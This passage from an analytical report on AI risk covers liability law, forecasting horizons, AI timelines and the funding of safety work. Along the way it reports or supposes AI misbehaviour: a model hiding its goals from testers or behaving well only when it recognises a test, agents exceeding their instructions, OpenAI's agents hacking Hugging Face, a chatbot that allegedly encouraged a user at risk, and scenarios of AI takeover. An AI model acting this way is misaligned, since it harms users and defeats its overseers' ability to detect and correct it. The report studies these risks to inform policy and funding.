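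The parents must show that ChatGPT's design contributed to the death, and American courts have not resolved whether a chatbot counts as a product. In a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims over the app's design could go ahead. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided the case.

In part of their complaint against OpenAI, the parents come close to alleging misalignment. They claim that OpenAI built the model to keep users engaged, and that the model agreed with their son when it should have steered him to help. If they win, OpenAI will have to pay for how its model behaved.

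Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, by contrast, concerned how the company obtained its training data. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

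The settlement was so large partly because American copyright law lets authors who registered their works in time claim between $750 and $150,000 per work without proving a loss. For 500,000 books, that is between $375 million and $75 billion. Victims of a misaligned agent have no comparable range of damages set by law, and each would have to prove a loss and its cause. The settlement shows that a developer can owe a great deal of money, but it is a poor guide to what courts would award for harmful behaviour by a model.

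American lawsuits involving generative AI are becoming more common. CSIS cites figures from the insurance start-up Testudo showing that their cumulative number rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That number started very low and could only go up, but it more than doubled in the last year of that period. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI in June 2026.

### European product liability law

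The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

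The directive also helps victims who would struggle to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. A developer whose model is a defective component of someone else's product can be liable alongside the manufacturer, and neither can use a contract with the victim to avoid liability.

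Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used solely for work, or the loss of personal data files. A family in a case like the one against OpenAI might therefore benefit. The bank could not use the directive to recover its $5 million, and customers whose refunds never arrived could not claim either, because their loss is purely financial. The directive also does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy.

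The directive places no upper limit on compensation, so it could apply to a catastrophe as well as to a single injury. But manufacturers generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might argue that no existing test could have revealed a model's hidden goal. Victims could reply that developers had warned for years that models might hide their goals, but knowing about a type of defect doesn't mean being able to find it in a particular model.

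The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims that product liability law does not cover, such as discrimination by an AI system. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. People harmed in these ways must still rely on national laws, which differ between member states.

### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

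California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under both laws the fines go to the state, and neither gives accident victims a new right to compensation.

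The fines are tiny for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the disclosures could matter more as evidence in court. If a developer published a framework promising a particular test, skipped the test and then had an accident, victims would have good evidence that it had not taken proper care. That could also encourage developers to promise less. Bills before the US Congress would go further, but none has become law.

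### How well liability predicts the rankings

Liability explains much of what deployers report. Their contracts leave them with nearly all the cost of wrong answers, and *Moffatt* suggests that they must also compensate customers who believed those answers. This is consistent with inaccuracy ranking first in McKinsey's trust survey. Cybersecurity and privacy also ranked high, and liability for them is similar, because a deployer answers to its customers and regulators for lost data while the amount the developer has to pay is capped.

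Two other risks fit less well. Intellectual property is the main risk that suppliers agree to cover for their customers, yet it still ranked fifth of the fifteen. Some respondents may have been thinking of the exceptions to the indemnity, or of employees giving company secrets to a chatbot. Suppliers do not cover discrimination, which is the subject of one of the most closely watched AI lawsuits, but equity and fairness ranked only ninth. Many companies may face little risk of such a claim because they do not use AI to hire people or approve loans.

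Frontier developers' ranking of AI risks does not match their past payouts. Anthropic's largest known settlement was over copyright, and the lawsuits over deaths concern individual users. Safety frameworks emphasise biological weapons and loss of control over a model, but no court has made a developer pay for either.

The possibility of future lawsuits explains somewhat more of the difference, because contracts would give a developer little protection after a catastrophe. OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill suggests it takes such lawsuits seriously. But Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023, before authors sued it and before California had a frontier AI law, and Amodei had been discussing the danger for a decade by then. Fear of liability is therefore probably not why developers first listed catastrophe as a risk, though it may help explain why they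 still do.

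## How far ahead each group looks and what it can see

When Anthropic wrote its first rules for catastrophic risks in 2023, it was planning for models that did not exist yet. Deployers and insurers plan over shorter periods and rely mostly on what has already gone wrong. This may explain some of the difference in rankings that liability does not explain.

### Planning periods

Most companies budget a year at a time, and a typical business insurance policy also lasts a year. The bank's risk officer therefore asks what the AI agent could cost before the next budget, and the insurer asks what could happen before renewal. Some liability policies pay claims that arrive decades later, as happened with asbestos, but only if the harm occurred while the policy was in force.

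The bank may grant a 25-year mortgage even though its budget covers only one year. It looks far ahead where its money is tied up for a long time, but it can replace a rented AI model within months.

Frontier developers also set short deadlines, but for work on dangers they expect later. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an automated system to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the target date was 1 January 2027, and the company finished in October 2026. Anthropic wanted the system because the company might later face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate.

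Researchers ask about much longer periods. Saeri and colleagues chose five years, while the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered risks up to 2100.

### Steady and rising hazards

Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in any year if it has not happened already. Over a one-year policy, the risk is 2%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the ten-year risk is about 18%. An underwriter of one-year policies and a ten-year planner could therefore agree on the yearly chance and still report risks that differ by a factor of about nine.

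Companies also discount future losses, because money they set aside today can earn a return before they need it. At an annual discount rate of 10%, a loss of $100 million in ten years counts as about $39 million today.

The hazard may not stay at 2%. If the danger comes from what models can do, it should grow as they improve, unless safeguards improve as fast. For illustration, the table compares the steady 2% hazard with one that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year.

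| Period | Risk with a steady 2% hazard | Risk with a hazard that doubles from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 years | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| 10 years | 18.3% | 72.2% |

Someone who looks one year ahead would consider the steady hazard twenty times worse, but over ten years the rising hazard is four times worse. The rising hazard is still worse over ten years after discounting. If the catastrophe would cost $100 million whenever it struck, the expected ten-year loss, discounted at 10%, is $31.7 million with the rising hazard and $11.4 million with the steady one. The hazard's growth rate therefore matters more than the discount rate, and it also determines how much a longer planning period matters.

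An insurer selling one-year policies could raise its price at each renewal if it knew the hazard was rising, but its claims would not show this. With the doubling hazard, there is an 88% chance of seven years without a catastrophe, and the hazard in the eighth year is 12.8%. An insurer that set its prices from past claims alone would probably be charging nothing for the risk at the start of that year.

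### When powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when a commercial AI system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

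The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because these dates assume the milestone arrives this century, the experts' figures imply an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts soon seemed to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

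People who work at a frontier developer expect faster progress than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of those staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. These answers are compatible with the panel's later dates, because AI could make a great discovery in chemistry long before it outperformed professionals in every office job.

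Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also expects rapid change. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and that even a president who wanted to stop them could not.

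A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also said that if developers do not slow down, there is perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if developers take no proactive steps. A steady risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. The difference does not show that Christiano expects the yearly risk to rise, because the 10% estimate, unlike the 50% estimate, allows for some precautions.

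If Christiano is right, a catastrophe could happen within the period an ordinary business plan covers. A company that plans three years ahead can ignore a catastrophe in 2050. Even if it looked that far ahead, at a 10% annual discount rate it would value a $100 million loss in 2050 at about $10 million today, and the same loss in three years at about $75 million.

A 10% risk of catastrophe within a year would also reverse the bank's ranking in the earlier example. The bank would lose all of its $50 million in assets in a catastrophe, so its expected loss from one would be $5 million, more than five times its expected loss from errors. It would still have almost no way to prevent the catastrophe.

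Short timelines affect developers' plans too, because protective work takes time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft. Otherwise, a rival could steal the methods and race ahead when a developer slowed down for safety. He thought fixing security would take months, possibly a year. He admitted that few people share his view.

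### What each group can see

A developer can test a model before anyone else uses it. A deployer learns from incidents in products already on sale, and an insurer learns from claims, which arrive later still. How much each of them would learn depends on what goes wrong:

| What happens | Developer's tests | Deployer's incident records | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's agent quotes last year's overdraft fee | No, because the price list is the bank's | Yes | Rarely, because the cost is small |
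| The agent promises refunds that never arrive | Perhaps, if the tests cover such promises | Yes, once customers complain | Yes, if customers claim and the policy covers it |
| A model becomes able to help make a biological weapon | Yes, if the tests work | Not until somebody is harmed | Not until somebody is harmed |
| A model hides its goals from its testers | Perhaps not | Not until it acts on them | Not until it causes a loss |

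Records of incidents and claims cover only things that have already gone wrong, so they omit any catastrophe that has never happened, however likely it is. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, but they cannot establish how likely anyone is to use it.

Developers use system cards to publish part of what they learn. The cards usually cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and misbehaviour during testing, and the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 also reported the survey of 16 employees. But a developer writes the card when it releases the model, so the card cannot include harm that happens afterwards. It also leaves out tests that the developer did not run or chose not to publish.

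The AI Incident Database covers harm and near misses involving many companies' systems, including frauds that no developer anticipated. It misses harm that nobody noticed or made public, and it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts how often people used the same systems without trouble.

Developers see some evidence of danger well before any loss occurs. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that security teams used its Claude models to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Flaws that engineers repair in time don't lead to incidents or insurance claims, so an insurer that studied only its claims would miss this evidence of how much damage attackers with a similar model could do.

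A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% a year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, there would still have been a 66% chance of four years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 99.6%. Four years without a catastrophe favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.5, which should hardly change the mind of someone with good reasons to believe the higher one.

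Unequal access explains only part of the difference between the groups, because much of the evidence is public. The bank's risk officer can download a system card the day a model comes out. Christiano's public argument relies partly on the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, which anyone could have read about. Deployers may overlook such evidence because it does not concern their own products.

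In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the Anthropic survey, Park (2026) notes that the 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would do next. The similarity also counts against the idea that staff simply know about better models. Sacher and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different experience of AI. Of the Americans who used AI at work, 26% said a task took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of the staff.

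Anthropic's employees also see more of what happens when AI does much of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Someone in that position can easily imagine losing track of what the agents are doing. By contrast, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search. But many of Anthropic's staff may have expected a lot from AI before they joined.

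Deployers can be well informed about their own use of AI without knowing much about the frontier. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), a paper on the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's website, compares American businesses' predictions of their AI use with what they later did. At first, adoption was slower than businesses had predicted. It was then briefly faster, and has recently been close to their predictions. A bank can accurately forecast how many of its staff will use an AI model next year but have no idea what that model's successor will be able to do.

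### Forecasters who look far ahead

Short planning periods do not seem to be the main reason people rank catastrophe low, because superforecasters thought it unlikely even over a long period. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave an average 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Both groups considered the same period, so its length cannot explain the eightfold difference.

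Sharing evidence did not close the gap either. The specialists and superforecasters had four months to discuss the risks, and they had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views. The superforecasters heard the specialists' reasons, though specialists may also have knowledge that is hard to put into an argument.

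Superforecasters did underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines four AI benchmarks from the tournament. On average, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given it 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that level in July 2025.

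Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People with better short-term records were neither more nor less worried about the long term, so the short-term results give little reason to think superforecasters also underestimate the danger.

Short-term accuracy may also be a poor test of who is right about catastrophes. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who always predicts that no disaster will occur will score well over a few years without one, even if they underestimate the risk.

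Beliefs about timing no longer separate the groups much either. On the 2026 panel, superforecasters expected the broad milestone three years sooner than experts did. Among superforecasters, 70% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. Someone can expect a good outcome overall and still fear a small chance of disaster, so these answers are only indirect evidence of how each group sees risk.

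The remaining disagreement seems to be about what happens once powerful AI exists. The chance of catastrophe by a given date is roughly the chance that such AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it causes a catastrophe before that date. Two people could both give a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and still differ tenfold on the total risk. If one thinks catastrophe would follow 10% of the time and the other 1%, their totals are 4% and 0.4%.

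Part of the disagreement may still be about how soon the harm would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a spring 2023 project that brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. According to 80,000 Hours, even sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe over the next 1,000 years. Such a sceptic accepts that AI could be dangerous but expects the danger to develop slowly enough for people to respond.

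The groups seem to agree more about dangers that researchers can test now. In a forum exchange titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a member of the institute said superforecasters and specialists have so far been relatively aligned on AI's biological and cyber risks. Researchers can measure whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work, and both groups can revise their estimates based on the results. There is no comparable experiment for whether people would keep control of an AI system far more capable than any that exists.

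## Who pays for safety work

Frontier developers, philanthropists, governments and deployers all pay for AI safety work. Philanthropists publish the most detailed figures and deployers publish almost none, so the published figures may not show who spends the most.

### Frontier developers

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12%. The two shares may overlap, because AI agents also do safety research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it reports such measurements to show the public and governments how AI development is going inside the company.

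Converting the 6% into dollars takes some guesswork. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. That total covers more than research. If research took half of it and the July week was typical, safety work used about $300 million of computing in the quarter. If research took a quarter, the figure is $150 million. These estimates exclude salaries. The July week may also not be typical, since one large experiment could change the share considerably.

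*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and said its new safety monitoring required about 20% more computing. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing and covers all its safety work, while OpenAI's 20% is the extra computing for monitoring alone, so the figures do not mean that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic. If OpenAI monitored only a tenth of its computing, for example, the overhead would add 2% to the total.

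Two developers that both reported the share of research computing they spend on safety might still define safety differently. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell, so a company could count that work under either heading. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every job on their chips and classify the jobs by common rules. They think strong auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. They could tolerate that error because they mainly want to measure research that makes models more capable, which takes 66% of computing in one of their examples. An equally large error in the safety share could be as large as the entire share Anthropic reported.

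Publications are another possible measure. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger had a language model judge by title whether 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind concerned safety. The safety share had risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic. But the method counts a short product announcement the same as a year of research, and the blogger concedes that Anthropic may have begun to publish more about its products.

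Anthropic probably has enough cash for its safety work. Mowshowitz puts its holdings at $131 billion before the stock-market listing. Computing power is scarcer, and a chip that runs a safety experiment cannot improve or serve a commercial model at the same time. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If so, the prospectus is a poor guide to the company's future spending.

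### Philanthropists

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations start) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

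Funders often pay their commitments over several years, so a billion dollars committed in 2026 will pay for less than a billion dollars of work that year. For example, the research group Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compares Coefficient Giving with ten other funders. These are its five largest for 2026:

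| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | In line with the funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | Estimate from grants and plans announced so far |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
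| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of a planned range of $20–40 million |

The bulletin's figures, including the smaller funders, add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, so a change in that one organisation's views could greatly change the field.

The totals are rough. The bulletin's $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the funder's own $351 million, probably because the two cover different sets of grants. According to the bulletin, its totals also count some money twice when one funder gives to another, but this is unlikely to change the overall picture. Adding the funding that recipients report would count more money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund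 and the science foundation Schmidt Sciences among the supporters of one research group, and the bulletin already includes all three.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is new to the field. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Only model safety is directly about how AI systems behave, and Zaremba does not say how much of the money will go to it. The foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion over a year across all its programmes, but much of that is for other purposes. Sources' *OpenAI’s quiet co-founder steps out* mentions $100 million for research on Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on the economy.

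Far more money may follow from the developers' rising share prices. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked about $40 billion a year of future giving to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). The company has also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, a stake that could be worth around $70 billion according to Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). If the fund paid out 5% of that value each year, it would give $3.5 billion, about twice the bulletin's 2026 forecast for all its funders combined. But public benefit is much broader than AI safety, and nobody can yet say how much of the money will go to safety research.

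Safety funding would then depend heavily on the success of the companies whose models it is meant to make safer. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked colleagues how likely the frontier developers were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One cited Claude's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Another colleague thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding could be less valuable if AI had stalled.

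Researchers funded by grants paid in an AI developer's shares may have to investigate that developer. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Redwood's main funder is independent of OpenAI, but a group that relied on a developer's shares would have more reason to soften a finding that could lower the share price.

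Coefficient Giving also says its work is now limited mainly by a shortage of staff rather than money. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Fast approvals like this help only if there are enough capable people to fund.

### Governments

The British government's largest grant programme for alignment research, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, is small by comparison. It began in 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Its first round awarded more than £27 million (about $36 million at the same exchange rate) to over 60 projects, with a limit of £1 million each.

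Some of the money is private. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft also contributed, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services offered computing. Schmidt Sciences also backs the project, so adding the project's total to the bulletin's would count some money twice.

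Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" when the UK government announced the project. He now leads Resolution, a new organisation to which the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million for alignment research, more than four times the government-led fund's entire first round.

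The AI Security Institute's second grant programme, *Strengthening AI Resilience*, has a different purpose. It gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in all, to protect infrastructure and public systems from AI-related risks. This work may make a power grid harder to disrupt, but it does not change how a model behaves.

Grants are only part of what governments spend on AI safety. The British institute also employs researchers and tests models itself, and the United States and the European Union have their own AI safety staff. Without comparable budget figures for that work, readers cannot tell from the grants how much governments spend in total or which of them spends most.

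### Deployers

The best clue to deployers' budgets is McKinsey's trust survey of roughly 500 organisations, in which enough respondents had invested at least $25 million in responsible AI for McKinsey to analyse them as a group. If only 25 organisations had invested that much, a number assumed here for illustration, their combined investment would be at least $625 million, more than the bulletin's total for philanthropists in 2025. Calculating the actual total would require the real number of organisations and the amount each invested.

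The organisations also decide for themselves what counts as responsible AI. A bank might count staff training, lawyers, security software and the clerk who approves refunds. It might have paid for some of these even if it had never bought an AI agent.

Nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main obstacle to responsible AI, up from about 50% a year earlier, though budgets were also a leading obstacle. Organisations with somebody clearly in charge of responsible AI scored 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those without. Much of a deployer's safety budget may therefore go on people and procedures rather than on changes to the model.

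### What the money buys

Sorting the spending by purpose gives a clearer comparison with the risk rankings than sorting it by payer:

| What the money buys | Who mainly pays | Whose ranking it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy checks, security, privacy and compliance | Deployers | Deployers |
| Safeguards against misuse, such as filters for questions about weapons | Frontier developers, with philanthropists paying for wider biosecurity | Frontier developers and experts |
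| Alignment and interpretability research | Frontier developers and philanthropists, with smaller sums from governments | Frontier developers, and experts who look at the chance of catastrophe |

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, so that people don't have to judge it by its answers alone. Their work could eventually help a bank explain why its AI agent refused a refund, but the bank is unlikely to pay for that research.

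Spending to prevent misuse is also growing. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million in 2026 by the time the organization published its figures. Some of this work would also help against natural epidemics, so the grants are not purely spending on AI risk.

Insurers mainly fear that one fault in a widely used model will affect thousands of clients, and no budget seems to be dedicated to preventing this. Research that makes such a model behave better would reduce the risk, but the funders described here pay for it for other reasons.

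The third row of the table also combines testing whether models are misaligned with work to align them, which a funder could treat separately. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) summarises an analysis of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for technical safety in 2024, which came to $28 million. About 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, leaving roughly $9 million for everything else. The $28 million is far below the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for the same year, which also covers security and fieldbuilding. The balance has probably shifted since, because the grant to Resolution alone is nearly six times as large as that whole sum.

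### Why payers leave some work to others

The bank whose complaints agent promised refunds it never issued could buy a filter that blocks any such promise unless the bank's records show the payment. If the filter costs $100,000 a year and saves the bank $300,000, the bank will buy it, and needs nobody else's agreement. The filter doesn't help the other 999 deployers that rent the same model.

The developer could instead retrain the model so that it stops making false promises. If this costs $40 million and saves each of the 1,000 deployers $300,000, the total saving is $300 million. No single deployer would pay $40 million for it, but the developer could add $50,000 to every deployer's fee, collect $50 million and leave each deployer $250,000 better off. Although retraining the model for one deployer benefits all the others, the developer can still charge for it, provided deployers can tell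 that the model has improved.

Suppose researchers could find a training method that prevents this type of misalignment in any model. The research would cost $200 million and be worth $150 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $750 million, but none of them would pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $40 million and come out $110 million ahead. But a developer that let the other four pay could use the published method and keep the full $150 million, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

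Economists call safety research a public good because one developer can use it without leaving less for others, and once it is published, it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A developer could earn more from its research by keeping the method secret and advertising a safer model, but its rivals' models would remain as dangerous as before.

The numbers are invented, and the logic is too pessimistic in one respect, since developers do pay for some research that their rivals can use. OpenAI, for example, contributed £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) to the Alignment Project. Publicity, access to outside researchers and concern about the danger could all explain the contribution. But it is small compared with the $150 million to $300 million of computing that Anthropic may have used for its own safety work in a single quarter.

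Philanthropists and governments can fund the safety work that developers leave undone, because they do not need to earn a return. Zaremba accepts that AI companies invest substantially in model safety, but argues that society also needs independent institutions, public infrastructure for checking models, and progress in alignment science. OpenAI likewise says the foundation will support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. The danger is that developers come to rely on this money and spend less of their own, and no one could tell from the published figures whether that had happened.

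### Whether demand for reliability will pay for alignment

Customers might pay for alignment without calling it that. An agent that exceeds its instructions costs a bank money, and most respondents to McKinsey's trust survey named security and risk concerns as an obstacle to using agents at full scale. A developer whose agents kept to their limits could therefore sell more of them. The UK government made this argument when it launched the Alignment Project, calling trust one of the largest barriers to adopting AI. The project included venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions", on the assumption that start-ups could sell some of the results.

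Commercial work and alignment research already overlap at frontier developers. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the same team trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, develops its character as an assistant, and tests how it behaves in unexpected conditions. In October 2026 the team published a report on unintended actions that Claude took in tests and in Anthropic's own work. Customers and safety researchers would want to know about such actions for the same reasons.

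Customers can pay to remove only the faults they notice. Suppose the bank's agent handles a million conversations a year. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 will appear about 100 times, and somebody will complain. If there were no failures in a million conversations, the bank could be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than about three per million conversations of that kind. But the bank would learn almost nothing about how the same model would behave if a developer let it help train its successor, because no bank customer ever puts it in that position.

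Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. Anthropic judges that the expected harm from undiscovered, severe context-dependent misalignment is low. But it acknowledges that some forms might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test could behave well in it and differently elsewhere.

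How serious the gap is depends on whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others, which researchers call generalisation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) studied this in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas to about zero, although it had practised giving advice rather than acting. It also helped to train on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

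Training the model directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. It improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. This is some evidence against the idea that commercial demand will be enough, because product teams that respond to complaints tend to work this way. For example, a team collects the conversations in which its agent falsely promised refunds and trains the agent not to do it again. The complaints stop, but the agent may have learned only to be careful about refunds.

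The same experiments give the optimists some support. If teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than correcting one fault at a time, a developer might choose that method only to sell a more reliable product, and get broader alignment as well. But fictional dilemmas are tests that researchers know how to build, and they cannot establish how a more capable model would act with real power and a real chance to avoid detection.

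Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging later in the year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Customers who want reliability will probably fund work on good behaviour in the situations they meet. Researchers don't yet know whether that behaviour extends to rarer and more dangerous situations, and customers have little reason to fund the research needed to find out.

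Some safety work even makes a developer less competitive. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power a task needs, a developer that dropped it could do 20% more of those tasks with the same computing power, and its customers would not notice unless an agent caused trouble. An incident like the hacking of Hugging Face gives customers a reason to ask how a developer supervises its agents, but only after the failure has already harmed someone.

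## Who will demand proof of alignment

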